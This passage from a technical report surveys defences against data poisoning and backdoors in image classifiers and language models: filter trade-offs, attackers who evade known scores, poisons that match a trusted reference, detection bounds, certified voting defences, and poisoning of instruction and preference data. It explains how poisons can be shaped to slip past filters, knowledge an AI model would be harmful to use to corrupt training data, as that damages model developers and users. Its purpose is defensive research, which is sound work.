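*Like Oil and Water* measured the effect on a model that classified faces from the CelebA collection as blond or not blond, where blond men were the rarest group. It compared ordinary EPIc with a version prevented from deleting under-represented examples. The lowest accuracy for any group was 40.5% with ordinary EPIc and 54.8% with the protected version. Overall accuracy, the usual measure, didn't reveal this damage, as it was 94.0% and 93.9%. The extra deletions also added almost no safety, as the backdoor succeeded 0.1% of the time with ordinary EPIc and 0.3% with the protected version. On a smaller set of bird photographs, the losses were 3 to 7 points, which random variation between runs could have produced.

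A test of a privacy filter gives a possible reason. The filter, described in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), removes training examples that a model is likely to memorise. The test used handwritten digits in two colours, one more common among even digits and the other among odd digits. The filter removed more digits with the rarer colour for their class, and the model's accuracy on those digits fell more. The paper also reports how easily a single digit's presence in the training data could be detected from the model, on a scale where 0 means no trace. Without the filter, the result was 1.145 for a digit with the rarer colour and 0.043 for one with the common colour. A model can learn a common example from others like it, but it has to memorise a rare one, much as it has to memorise many poisons.

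Whole classes can also lose data, as the attacked class in CIFAR-100 did during SCR cleaning. But the harm may be smaller than the earlier comparison with perfect filtering suggests, because a model trained on the complete, unpoisoned dataset reached only 87.0% on that class, close to the 86.3% after SCR.

The Alan Turing Institute's short guide *Data Poisoning Detection* lists the loss of legitimate but unusual examples as a limitation of these methods. To check for this loss, a defender has to measure the false-positive rate separately for each group, using trusted examples from that group. Thirty examples per group are hardly enough, because even if the filter flags none of them, the group's true rate could still be almost 10%.

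If the defender has enough trusted examples and knows which group each new example belongs to, they can also give each group its own threshold, so that every group loses the same share of clean data. An unusual group will have a higher threshold, so poisons that resemble its members will be more likely to get through.

Giving rare examples extra weight after filtering isn't a safe remedy. *Like Oil and Water* tested Just Train Twice, a method that trains one model, finds the examples it gets wrong, and repeats those examples many times when training a second model. On CelebA, the method selected 97% of the blond men for repetition, but also 99.9% of the poisons. The backdoor then succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers kept the poisons out of the repeated examples. When the paper combined such methods with EPIc filtering, strong filtering removed too many of the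 rare examples for the extra weight to help, while weak filtering left poisons that the extra weight amplified.

### Alternatives to deletion

Deletion is the only response that Dey and Islam tested. They suggest trying others because catching more poisons eventually stopped helping.

Correcting labels keeps the content, but it requires higher precision than deletion. In the truck-to-deer attack, relabeling the images flagged at the threshold that catches 90% of the flipped labels could repair 1,350 labels and would make 69 correct ones wrong. In the dog-to-cat attack, it would make 2,082 correct labels wrong and miss 150 flipped ones. The dataset would then contain about 2,230 wrong labels, more than the attacker's original 1,500.

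**Down-weighting** makes each flagged example count for less in training. If each flagged image in the 500-poison example counts for a tenth, the 970 clean ones still contribute a little, but the 499 poisons have roughly the weight of 50. Whether that is few enough to prevent harm depends on the attack. FLTrust works similarly, and in one test described earlier the backdoor was still slowly getting stronger when training stopped. Down-weighting therefore suits ordinary labelling mistakes better than backdoors, which may need only a few examples.

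Human review can recover clean data that was flagged by mistake, but its value depends on whether reviewers can recognise the poison. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, annotators caught most poisons with changed labels but few clean-label ones. The table applies the annotators' error rates to the 1,469 images flagged in the 500-poison example.

| Response to flagged images | Poisons left in training | Clean images lost |
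|---|---|---|
| Delete all of them | 1 | 970 |
| Review, if the poisons have changed labels | about 41 | about 87 |
| Review, if the poisons are clean-label | about 430 | about 87 |

In the last row, reviewers return most of the poisoned images to the training set. The number of clean images lost may also be an underestimate, since flagged images are more unusual than average and reviewers may reject more of them.

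Reviewing a small random sample of the flagged images is a quick way to find out whether there is an attack. If 34% of the flagged images are poisons with obviously wrong labels, a sample of 50 will contain about 17. If only 5% are, the sample has about an 8% chance of containing none. Ordinary labelling mistakes will also turn up, so the reviewer should look for a pattern, such as many errors from one contributor or in one direction.

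**Quarantine** keeps a suspicious batch out of training while the defender investigates, so a false alarm delays clean data instead of discarding it. The defender can also request and test a second batch from the same source. In the earlier example with 1,000 batches, the uncorrected test flagged about 88, of which 40 were poisoned. If each of those sources sends a new batch that is poisoned or clean as before, a second test at the 5% level flags about 32 of the poisoned sources and 2 of the clean ones. This catches twice as many poisoned sources as Benjamini-Hochberg at q = 5%, with about one more false alarm, and requires new data from only 88 sources.

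The second test needs a different reference set, because errors in the first set would produce the same false alarms. An attacker who knows that a batch is in quarantine can send a clean second batch. The defender should therefore keep the first batch out of training until someone has explained why it failed, even if the second one passes.

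## Poisons that match the reference

If the poisons in a batch match the trusted reference on every quantity a filter measures, the filter treats them as clean data, and moving the threshold doesn't help. Researchers have studied such poisons since at least 2018, and their results show what an attacker gives up to avoid detection.

### Correct labels

Shafahi and colleagues introduced feature collisions in 2018, and Turner and colleagues described clean-label backdoors in 2019. A person would agree with every label in these attacks, unlike in the earlier BadNets attack, which relied on false labels.

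Han and colleagues tested the neighbour vote (Deep k-NN) against three clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, none of which uses a trigger. Each poisoned dataset contained 500 poisons, and each row of the table covers 20 datasets. Attack strength is the most that any pixel may change, on a scale of 255.

| Attack | Strength | Poisons found, of 500 | Attack success, no filter | Attack success after the vote |
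|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 8 | 34 | 15% | 0% |
| Feature collision | 16 | 85 | 25% | 10% |
| Feature collision | 22 | 115 | 35% | 10% |
| Bullseye polytope | 8 | 65 | 100% | 20% |
| Bullseye polytope | 16 | 176 | 100% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 22 | 219 | 95% | 10% |
| Gradient matching | 8 | 19 | 75% | 10% |
| Gradient matching | 16 | 39 | 95% | 10% |
| Gradient matching | 22 | 56 | 100% | 5% |

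The vote found between 4% and 44% of the poisons, yet afterwards no attack succeeded more than 20% of the time. Each row covers 20 trials, so the difference between 0% and 10% is only two datasets. The vote also deleted about 187 clean images in every row, a false-positive rate of 0.4%.

One explanation is that some poisons matter much more than others. Han and colleagues also used Meta-Sift as a filter, deleting the 1,000 images it ranked lowest. Against the strongest version of gradient matching, Meta-Sift found 59 poisons and the neighbour vote found 56, but the attack succeeded 60% of the time after Meta-Sift and 5% after the vote. A poison that gets its target misclassified often has to resemble images of another class, and a neighbour vote removes such images. The poisons the vote misses may mostly be ineffective, as De Gaspari and colleagues found with their own filter. In the table,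 the stronger versions of each attack were also easier to find, which fits this explanation.

The retraining may have helped too. Against the weakest version of gradient matching, all five filters cut the success rate from 75% to 20% or less, even though one of them, Meta-Sift, found only 24 of the 500 poisons. The retrained models were also 4 to 7 points less accurate than the undefended one, and the vote's deletion of 205 images is unlikely to explain that drop. A fair test would be to delete the same number of images at random and retrain in the same way, as Yang and colleagues did for SCR.

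Clean-label backdoors were harder to stop. Han and colleagues tested four of them, each poisoning 10% of the images in one class. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded 90% to 94% of the time. On three of the four, activation clustering left the success rate at 89% or more, and SPECTRE left it between 56% and 90%. SAGE, which was given two known poisons, reduced the rates for all four to between 13% and 46%. A filter called FLARE reduced the rates for the same three attacks to between 7% and 10%, but models trained on the data it kept were only 46% to 55% accurate.

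### An attacker who knows the score

Dey and Islam gave the attacker the defender's feature network and scoring code. The attacker could choose which labels to flip, but only among images whose scores would stay below a limit. The centre margin had been the best score in every earlier comparison, but when the attacker chose flips to evade it, it detected 1.4% of the flipped dog labels. Neighbour disagreement, which had done worse in the earlier comparisons, detected 58.5% of the same flips.

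Neighbour disagreement is harder to evade than the centre margin because it is coarse. With 20 neighbours, an image can stay under the limit only if enough of them already have the wrong class's label. At the same limit, the attacker could place 579 flips that the centre margin would miss, but only 5 that neighbour disagreement would.

Switching to the score the attacker didn't prepare for hardly helped the trained model. When the flips were chosen to evade neighbour disagreement, switching to the centre margin raised the attack success rate from 13.8% to 15.8%. When they were chosen to evade the centre margin, the attack success rates with the two scores were 24% and 22%, the near-tie mentioned earlier.

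All these rates are far below the unrestricted attack's 94.7%. Deletion accounts for only four or five points of the difference, so most of it comes from the restriction. Labels that look plausible when flipped apparently don't work well for planting a backdoor. Dey and Islam caution that their attacker chooses which labels to change but not what to change them to, and doesn't redesign the attack around the restriction. An attacker without these limits would probably see a smaller drop.

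### Counting the labels that could change unnoticed

Dey and Islam also tried to predict where a label filter will work. For an ordered pair of classes, such as dog to cat, they compute what each dog image's neighbour disagreement would be if it were labelled "cat". They count the images that would score 0.5 or less, meaning that at least half of their neighbours are already labelled "cat". This requires features and correct labels, but doesn't require running an attack or training a model.

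| Pair | Labels that could change unnoticed | AUPRC of the trimmed centre margin | Attack success, no filter | Attack success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 0 | 0.98 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Car to truck | 72 | 0.79 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cat to dog | 82 | 0.79 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dog to cat | 265 | 0.73 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

The filter removed the backdoor completely where the count was zero and left about a quarter of the attack otherwise. For truck to deer, an attacker who had to stay within even a loose limit on the score rarely succeeded. With a limit of 0.9, the success rate fell from 99.9% to 1.7%.

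The evidence for this rule is limited. Of the 90 ordered pairs in CIFAR-10, 29 have a count of zero, and Dey and Islam trained models for only one of them. Among the other three pairs they trained models for, the count rises from 72 to 265 while the success rate stays the same, so the count predicts how hard the flips are to find but not how much damage remains. The count is also a lower bound, because flipped labels that lie close together make each other look normal.

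The table also mixes two scores. The count describes what neighbour disagreement would miss, but the filter in the last column used the trimmed centre margin. The attack also flipped 1,500 labels, far more than 265, so most of its flips could not have passed unnoticed. The count may therefore mainly measure how much two classes overlap. A defender with a small trusted set could only estimate the count, since the calculation uses the correct labels of all 50,000 images.

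### Genuine examples that teach another task

An attacker may not need to alter any data. Sen and colleagues studied batches containing only genuine, correctly labelled examples from a public pool, selected so that a model trained on them learns a different, hidden task. In one case the batch contained photographs of oranges and apples, and the hidden task was to tell women from men. The checker compared each batch with the pool using maximum mean discrepancy on content and label together, and flagged none of them.

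The effect on the model could be large. In an initial search, the best set of 20 handwritten sixes and nines gave a loss of 0.337 on telling handguns from phones, where guessing gives 0.693. For oranges and apples, the best loss was 0.584. The best set of newsgroup posts reached only 0.661 on telling Christian from atheist posts. Sen and colleagues report that, after further optimisation, models trained on the selected sets did much better on new test data than those trained on random sets, and in many cases nearly as well as those trained directly on the hidden task.

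But the check used the very cautious alarm threshold described earlier. With a pool of 1,200 examples and a batch of 20, the threshold is 1.06, and a batch of genuine examples from the same pool would rarely score close to that. For a batch of 500, the threshold falls to 0.28, which is still loose. It is not yet known how many of these batches would pass a permutation test.

Sen and colleagues expect larger batches to be harder to disguise, because their test becomes more sensitive with more examples. Their setting also favours the attacker, who supplies the model's entire training set. The model was a simple logistic regression trained on fixed features, so a few dozen examples could determine what it learned. The same examples would have much less influence if they were mixed into a large clean dataset.

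### Filters without a trusted reference

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang showed how much damage informed attackers can do to a whole model. They tested five filters that each deleted the most unusual 5% of each class. Each filter used a different measure of how unusual an example was: its distance to the class centre, its position along the line between the two class centres, its distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour, its training loss, or how far it lay outside the main directions in which the data varies.

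They trained linear classifiers on data to which the attacker had added 3% poisoned examples. With any of the five filters in place, the error rate rose from 3% to 24% on a spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. Older attacks, which were not designed to evade filters, failed against the same defences. Flipping labels alone was much less effective, so these attackers needed control over the content.

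The poisons passed the centre-based filters because they stayed within the allowed range, and they passed the other filters because they lay close to each other, which made each one look normal. This closeness helped only because the defender fitted the filters to the poisoned data. A filter like the one by Paudice and colleagues, which measures distance to the nearest trusted examples, isn't affected by how close the poisons are to each other.

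A trusted reference would help the centre-based filters less, because poisons making up 3% of the data barely move a class centre. Attacks prepared against filters fitted to clean data were still effective, since a poison inside the allowed range passes even if the range was computed from trusted data.

Earlier work had proved that the two centre-based filters were enough to limit the damage on some datasets, including photographs of dogs and fish and handwritten ones and sevens. The attackers in the experiments also knew the clean data, the test data and the training method, which is unusual. When they were wrong about the training method, the filter based on training loss prevented much of the damage, but the other four did not. The results cover linear models, and Koh, Steinhardt and Liang leave it open whether such attacks work on neural networks.

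Poisoning 3% of the data can add 21 percentage points of error because ordinary training minimises a loss that has no upper limit, so a few extreme examples can outweigh many normal ones. If training minimised the number of mistakes directly, the same poisons could add only about 3 points, at least on the training set.

### A limit on every test

These results concern particular filters. A short calculation gives a limit that holds for all of them.

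Suppose clean examples follow a distribution P and the attacker's poisons follow a distribution R. If poisons make up a share e of the data, examples in the batch follow

Q = (1 − e)P + eR

P, Q and R describe only what the test measures, for instance the four combinations of a word and a label. A batch test is a rule that raises an alarm for some possible batches and not for others. Its false-positive rate is the probability of drawing one of the alarming batches when all n examples come from P, and its true-positive rate is the probability when they come from Q. The largest gap that any rule can achieve between these two probabilities is called the total variation distance (TV). Writing Pⁿ and Qⁿ for n independent draws,

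true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(Pⁿ, Qⁿ)

This distance is hard to compute for large n, but the chi-square divergence gives an upper bound on it. The chi-square divergence χ²(Q‖P) is the sum of (Q − P)²/P over all cells, which is the statistic from the invoice test with shares in place of counts. The bound takes four steps:

1. Let L be the probability of a batch under Qⁿ divided by its probability under Pⁿ. Over clean batches, L averages 1, and the total variation distance is half the average of |L − 1|.
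2. An average of absolute values is never larger than the square root of the average square. The distance is therefore at most half the square root of the average of (L − 1)².
3. That average equals the average of L² minus 1. The examples are independent, so L is a product of n factors, and the average of L² is (1 + χ²(Q‖P))ⁿ.
4. Since Q − P = e(R − P), χ²(Q‖P) equals e² × χ²(R‖P).

Together, these give

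true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ ½ × √((1 + e² × χ²(R‖P))ⁿ − 1)

If R equals P on the measured features, χ²(R‖P) and the right-hand side are both zero. The test then flags poisoned batches no more often than clean ones, regardless of its formula or the batch size. The same reasoning applies to a score for single examples, where the gap is at most the total variation distance between P and R.

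A test that catches 80% of poisoned batches with a 5% false-positive rate has a gap of 75 percentage points between the two rates. Under the bound, this gap is possible only if n × e² × χ²(R‖P) is at least about 1.18. The table applies this condition to the invoice emails when inserted poisons make up 1% of a batch.

| Inserted emails | χ²(R‖P) | Smallest batch that could suffice |
|---|---|---|
| All contain "invoice" and are labelled ham | 9 | 1,300 |
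| Same totals for word and label as clean mail, but "invoice" always goes with ham | 0.25 | 47,000 |
| Same mix of word and label as clean mail | 0 | none |

A real test needs more data than the bound requires. When an attacker changes 1% of the labels in a batch of 1,000 emails in the way described earlier, the bound allows a detection rate of up to 52%. The chi-square test catches about 9% of such batches, and even a test designed for this attack would catch only about 20%. The bound also assumes that the defender knows P exactly, and a finite reference set makes detection harder.

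At the other extreme, the poisons may have a measured feature that clean data never has. χ²(R‖P) is then infinite, and one such example can justify an alarm. Detection is limited only by the chance that a batch contains no poison, so the gap can't exceed 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. With one poison per 10,000 examples and batches of 1,000, this limit is 9.5%.

A poison can match P on everything the test measures and still do harm, because the model trains on more than the test measures. If R equalled P in every respect, the poisons would just be more clean data. But this calculation assumes independent draws, and Sen and colleagues' batches show that an attacker can still do some harm by choosing individually ordinary examples together.

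### Larger batches and richer features

As with the chi-square test, a larger batch helps only if the share of poisons stays roughly the same. If the attacker inserts a fixed number m, then e is m/n, and the quantity that must reach 1.18 becomes m² × χ²(R‖P)/n, which shrinks as the batch grows. In language models of every size tested, 250 poisons were enough for an attack to succeed. With that many poisons and a χ²(R‖P) of 1, no test can reach 80% detection at a 5% false-positive rate once the batch has more than about 53,000 examples. If all the poisons fall in a cell that holds 1% of clean data, the limit rises to about 5.2 million examples. A defender therefore gains more by pooling everything one contributor has sent than by pooling data from many contributors, because the other contributors' clean data dilutes the poisons.

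Richer features help in a different way, by making R and P differ. If the defender knows P exactly, measuring an extra feature can never make the two distributions harder to tell apart. A test that considers two words together detects an attack that single-word tests miss, the earlier one in which an email is spam exactly when it contains one of the two words but not both.

The computation needed rises quickly with the number of words in each combination. The 10,000-word vocabulary mentioned earlier gives 50 million pairs, but 167 billion combinations of three. Mohus and colleagues note that their attack extends to associations among three or more features. Most of these combinations won't occur in a small reference set, so the defender has no expected frequency to compare with, and this becomes an obstacle long before computation does.

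Using a neural network's features avoids having to list combinations, and the larger of Dey and Islam's two frozen networks found flipped labels better than the smaller one. But Koh, Steinhardt and Liang doubt that better models of realistic data will solve the problem. Even if a filter judges perfectly whether each example is plausible, an attacker can still shift the averages the model learns from by sending too many plausible examples of one kind. Checking examples one at a time will miss this excess, though a batch test can detect it if it is large enough.

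### Backdoors that look like ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that the distinction this report has drawn so far between poison and clean data is hard to make for backdoors. They added hats to some of the cat photographs in ImageNet without changing the labels. The labels were still correct, but the trained model tended to classify other animals and objects as cats when they had a hat.

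Khaddaj and colleagues also point to backdoors that nobody planted. A model trained on unaltered ImageNet tends to predict "tennis ball" when a small tennis ball appears in a picture of something else. In CIFAR-10, antlers make a model more likely to predict "deer". They conclude that without assumptions about the clean data or the attack, no detector can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature. They support this with examples but give no formal proof.

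A trusted reference is one such assumption, and it settles some of these cases. If 1% of the trusted cats wear hats and 10% of the cats in a new batch do, a comparison can detect the difference if the features capture hats and the reference has enough cats to show how rare hats are. A reference with 30 images per class probably contains no cat with a hat. In the tennis ball case, the batch matches the reference perfectly, so no comparison with clean data will reveal the tennis ball, although someone can still exploit it.

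Khaddaj and colleagues propose another assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as how much adding one training example with that feature changes the model's output on examples that have it. To estimate this for CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the images. They then searched for the group of images that reinforce each other most.

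They tried this on eight backdoor attacks, deleting 10% of the training images in seven cases and 20% in the other. Without a defence, accuracy on images with the trigger ranged from 11% to 76%. The defence raised it to between 83% and 85% in all eight cases, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Activation clustering barely helped against most of the same attacks.

With 20% deletion, the first estimate of the backdoor's strength was wrongly zero, because half of the dataset already contained so many poisons that one more made no difference. Training on random subsets of 30% fixed this and raised the AUROC of the strength estimate from 0.61 to 0.99, but a defender who doesn't know the number of poisons would have to try several sizes. The assumption can also be wrong, in which case the method removes genuine examples of a strong natural feature. Khaddaj and colleagues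 reply that such a feature would make a better trigger than the attacker's own.

### Keeping the test secret

The bound also covers secret tests, including the keyed tests of Cheng and colleagues, because it holds for every rule the defender might draw. Secrecy is useful when the attacker can match some features but not all, because an attacker who doesn't know the score has to match everything the defender might plausibly measure rather than satisfy only that score.

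Two parts of SAGE are secret in this way. Han and colleagues train its feature network separately, so an outsider without a copy can't calculate similarities. The defender also picks the verified examples after the poisoning, so even an attacker with the network doesn't know which images SAGE will compare. Han and colleagues didn't test either protection against an informed attacker. Secrecy also wouldn't fix the weakness mentioned earlier, because an attacker could still make the poisons more varied.

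Dey and Islam's experiment suggests that a secret choice between two scores isn't enough, since switching scores gained almost nothing. Both scores used the same feature network, which the attacker had. A private network might have made more difference, but it would still make errors similar to those of public networks if it were trained on similar images.

### Training that tolerates some poisons

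A defender who can't count on finding the poisons can instead limit their effect. *Certified* defences prove that no attack below a certain size can change a given prediction, whatever the poisons look like, so the guarantee also covers poisons that match the reference perfectly.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) describes a simple way to limit the influence of each poison. The defender divides the training data into k parts, trains a separate classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. A fixed formula (a hash function) assigns each example to a part using only the example itself, so adding a poison doesn't change where other examples go. Each inserted poison therefore affects only one classifier.

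Suppose 250 classifiers vote on a photograph, 170 for "dog", 60 for "cat" and 20 for other classes. Inserting or deleting one training example can at most turn one vote for "dog" into a vote for "cat", which reduces the lead of 110 by 2. A tie would take at least 55 insertions or deletions, so 54 can't change the answer. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion and an insertion, and may affect two classifiers, so the guarantee covers only 27 alterations. A variant for flipped labels gives stronger guarantees.

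In one test, the method certified its predictions on at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted or deleted training images. The guarantee covers each prediction separately, including predictions on images with a trigger. A certified prediction can still be wrong, because the classifiers may agree on a wrong answer.

Splitting the training data among many classifiers lowers accuracy. If a defender splits CIFAR-10 into 250 parts, each classifier learns from 200 images, or about 20 per class. According to Khaddaj and colleagues, such methods can certify against only small numbers of poisons while staying competitive in accuracy, because many of the features a model needs occur in only a few examples. A rare feature may appear in two or three of the 250 parts, and the classifiers that learned it are outvoted by the rest. Filters also tend to delete the examples that contain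 these rare features.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee by using each example to train several classifiers according to a fixed pattern. In bagging, a related method, each classifier trains on a random sample of the data, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that bagging's guarantees are only probabilistic.

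Defences may not have much room for improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if the most data-efficient learner for a task needs n clean examples to get a prediction right, then no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisons in a training set of N examples. Voting with that learner comes within a constant factor of this limit. If N is 50,000 and n is 1,000, the limit would be on the order of 50 poisons.

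This limit grows with the dataset, so voting works better on larger datasets against an attacker who can place only a few hundred examples. Batch tests work worse on them, because a fixed number of poisons is harder to detect among more data. However, voting requires the defender to train and run many models instead of one.

Other certificates apply to a single model. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates bounds on how far a poisoning attack could change the result of training, even if the attacker knows the data, the model and all its settings. The bounds are sound, so they never understate the danger, but they may be too cautious to certify some safe predictions. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) removes this excess caution for standard training methods by solving for the worst case exactly, but mixed-integer programming can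 quickly become too slow as models grow. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) bases its certificates on f-divergences, the family of measures that includes total variation and chi-square.

A defender can combine voting with a reference check and keep the guarantee if the filter compares each example with a fixed trusted set. Inserting one poison then changes the filtered data by at most one example, so the count of votes remains valid. The proof no longer holds if the filter computes neighbours, class centres or thresholds from the incoming data, because one poison can change which clean examples the filter deletes and may then affect many classifiers at once.

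## Instruction and preference data for language models

Most of the experiments described so far used photographs, each with one of a fixed set of labels. Language models instead learn from text, usually in three stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of documents. In instruction fine-tuning, it learns from prompts paired with good responses. In preference training, it learns from comparisons in which a rater picks the better of two responses. "Content" and "label" mean something different at each stage.

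| Training data | Content | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Document | The words so far | The next word |
| Instruction example | The prompt | The response |
| Preference pair | The prompt and two responses | The response that the rater preferred |

Someone who contributes instruction examples can often write both the prompt and the response. For preference data, *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the most realistic attacker as a rater who can change only which response is marked as preferred.

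### One prompt, many acceptable responses

In an image dataset with ten classes, a photograph of a dog has only one correct label, so a filter can check whether another label fits better than the given one. But many different responses to a prompt such as "Write a birthday message for a colleague" are good, and a small trusted reference set may contain one of them or none. A new response that differs from the reference set is usually harmless.

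Even translation, where the range of right answers is fairly narrow, causes many false alarms. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, use a small translation model as the reference:

1. The reference model translates the source text.
2. The filter splits the suspect translation into sentences and measures what share of each sentence's two-word sequences also occur in the reference translation.
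3. The lowest share becomes the example's score, so that one malicious sentence can't hide in a long response.
4. The filter flags the example if the score is below 10%.

This caught 98% to 100% of the poisons, but it also flagged 11% to 15% of the clean translations. A reference model almost eight times as large still flagged 14% of the clean translations, which suggests that most of the false alarms came from legitimate differences in wording.

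The method groups the flagged responses by their characteristic words, then treats the most scattered group as clean and all the others as poison. In the main translation tests, this reduced the false-positive rate to 0.0% and still caught at least 96% of the poisons. It works because all the poisons from one attack contained the same malicious sentence, so an attacker who varied the wording could defeat it. In a smaller test with 1% poisons, it caught only 65% of them for one type of trigger. On a question-answering dataset with no poisons, it still deleted 9.4% of the examples. Chen and colleagues say that open-ended answers remain difficult because researchers have no good automatic way to measure their quality.

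### Word frequencies, embeddings and language-model judges

The simplest check compares how often each word occurs in the new data and in a reference corpus. If a strange word occurs 250 times in the new data and at most once in a reference corpus of the same size, the check flags the examples that contain it. Like any check that looks at prompts and responses separately, it misses an attack that changes only which responses go with which prompts.

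An embedding check turns each prompt-response pair into a vector and looks for outliers or suspicious groups, as the image filters do. The vector may mostly reflect the topic, so a harmful response on the right topic could look normal. Another language model can also be used to flag suspicious pairs.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested all three in *Phantom Transfer*. They first checked that the word-frequency filter and the judge worked on a standard backdoor dataset with an unusual trigger word. They then tried both on four subtler datasets of ordinary-looking prompts and responses, which make a model trained on them more favourable to a particular politician, religion or country.

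| Data | Word frequencies | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Standard backdoor: poisons flagged | 100% | 100% |
| Standard backdoor: clean examples flagged | 0.0% | 6.0% |
| Clean dataset: examples flagged | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Subtle datasets: poisons flagged | 4.1–5.1% | 0.1–1.2% |
| Subtle datasets, filter adapted to the attack | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |

The filters flagged the subtle poisons about as often as clean data, or less often. For the last row, the word-frequency filter used a clean version of the same dataset as its reference, which is a closer match than a real defender is likely to have. The judge received a full description of the attack. In a separate test, a judge with a detailed description caught every example of two other attacks, which encode information in harmless-looking answers, and flagged no clean examples.

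Draganov and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on what remained of the subtle datasets and asked it 50 versions of a question about its favourite leader, religion or country. Models trained on clean data almost never named the attacker's target. When 10% of the poisoned data was deleted at random, GPT-4.1 named the target in 33% to 80% of its answers, depending on the target. When the informed judge filtered the data instead, the range was 22% to 66%.

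Having another model reword every response lowered the range to between 8% and 60%. Some reductions were large, such as GPT-4.1 mini's drop from 78% to 24% for one target, although Draganov and colleagues call such reductions marginal. No defence reliably removed the effect. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE, all applied to embeddings, left rates of 30% to 82% in GPT-4.1 mini.

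They also trained a classifier on real examples of the poison. It distinguished between clean data and the four poisoned datasets with about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Using it as a filter stopped the attack for only one of the four targets. But weak evidence about single examples can add up over a whole dataset. With 1,000 test examples, 30% accuracy would be about eight standard errors above guessing. A classifier two-sample test might therefore detect that a dataset is poisoned even when no filter can pick out the poisoned examples. The defender would need a well-matched clean reference set, and some of the 30% accuracy may come from distinguishing the poisoned datasets from each other.

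### Poisons that answer the prompt

Even a response that fits its prompt perfectly can do harm. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied poisons that make a fine-tuned model more likely to reveal other contributors' questions. For one model, mixing 100 poisons with 5,040 clean maths examples raised the share of questions they could recover almost word for word from 2.4% to 8.4%. They then tested several filters on this mixture. The table shows the results for a judge and for CVDD, which learns what normal text looks like and flags outliers.

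| Filter | What it examined | Poisons caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | Prompts | 0% | 0% |
| CVDD | Responses | 38.8% | 36.9% |
| CVDD | Prompt-response pairs | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| Language-model judge | Prompt-response pairs | 4.1% | 1.7% |

These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 1.3% for CVDD on responses and 4.6% for the judge, so the judge flagged clean examples slightly more often than poisons. It screened for poor, unsafe or private material, but the poisons were harmless-looking answers that followed the prompt. CVDD worked best on responses alone, so it was probably detecting unusual responses rather than mismatches between prompts and responses.

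Another detector, DATE, seems to have caught 40% of the poisoned examples when it examined only prompts, but its precision was 2%. Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicates before running the detectors, and the figures suggest that only about five distinct poisoned prompts remained, of which DATE found two. If so, counting repeated prompts before removing them might have exposed this attack more easily than any of the detectors, though an attacker could evade that check by varying the wording.

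Filters based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, can miss poisoned data. Defenders usually flag high values, but poisoned text can have lower perplexity than clean text. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), poisoned responses had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for clean ones.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) ranked examples by their training loss after a model had learned from the poisoned data. On three tasks, the AUROC was 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000, meaning that nearly every poison had a lower loss than nearly every clean example. Flagging the lowest losses instead would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. But a defender doesn't know in advance whether to flag high or low losses, and the test used equal numbers of poisons and clean examples. In a real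 dataset, even a few clean examples with very low losses could outnumber the poisons.

*GradSentry*, the gradient filter mentioned earlier, measures how evenly an example's gradient is spread over its 16 strongest directions and flags examples with an even spread. It caught every poison in 16 tests on question-answering data. But on one of the four datasets, its F1 scores of about 70 to 73 imply that it flagged 8% to 10% of the clean examples. All the attacks trained the model to add the same malicious link to its answers, so these results don't show how well the filter would find poisons with varied, natural responses.

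Image captions may be easier to check because the picture limits what a good caption can contain. Across 19 poisoned collections of images and captions, *TraceGuard* caught an average of 98.4% of the poisons and flagged 5.4% of the clean pairs. Three older filters caught between 7% and 47% of the poisons.

### Preference labels and honest disagreement

A preference label has only two possible values, but honest raters can disagree about which is right. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) therefore treats the label as a random choice whose probability depends on the prompt and the two responses. In the common Bradley-Terry model, each response has a reward r, and

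P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If response A's reward is 1 higher than response B's, honest raters prefer A 73% of the time, so a vote for B is weak evidence of poisoning. If it is 4 higher, they prefer A 98% of the time, so a vote for B is much stronger evidence.

A defender can estimate these rewards with a trusted reward model, which is trained to score responses. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested two such scores on poisoned preferences between generated images. The first flags pairs whose preferred image has a low reward, and the second flags pairs whose preferred image has a low reward relative to the rejected one. Their AUROCs were 0.657 and 0.670, respectively. At a false-positive rate of 5%, they caught only 8.6% and 4.5% of the poisons, so the second did no better than random flagging despite its higher AUROC.

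Trusted comparisons can also reveal labels that damage the reward model. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each training label increased the loss on a small trusted set. They flipped 6.6% of 15,000 labels to favour longer responses, and in a separate test flipped 4.2% to favour flattering ones. The estimates detected the flipped labels with an AUROC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery, while distance-based and confidence-based scores reached about 0.6.

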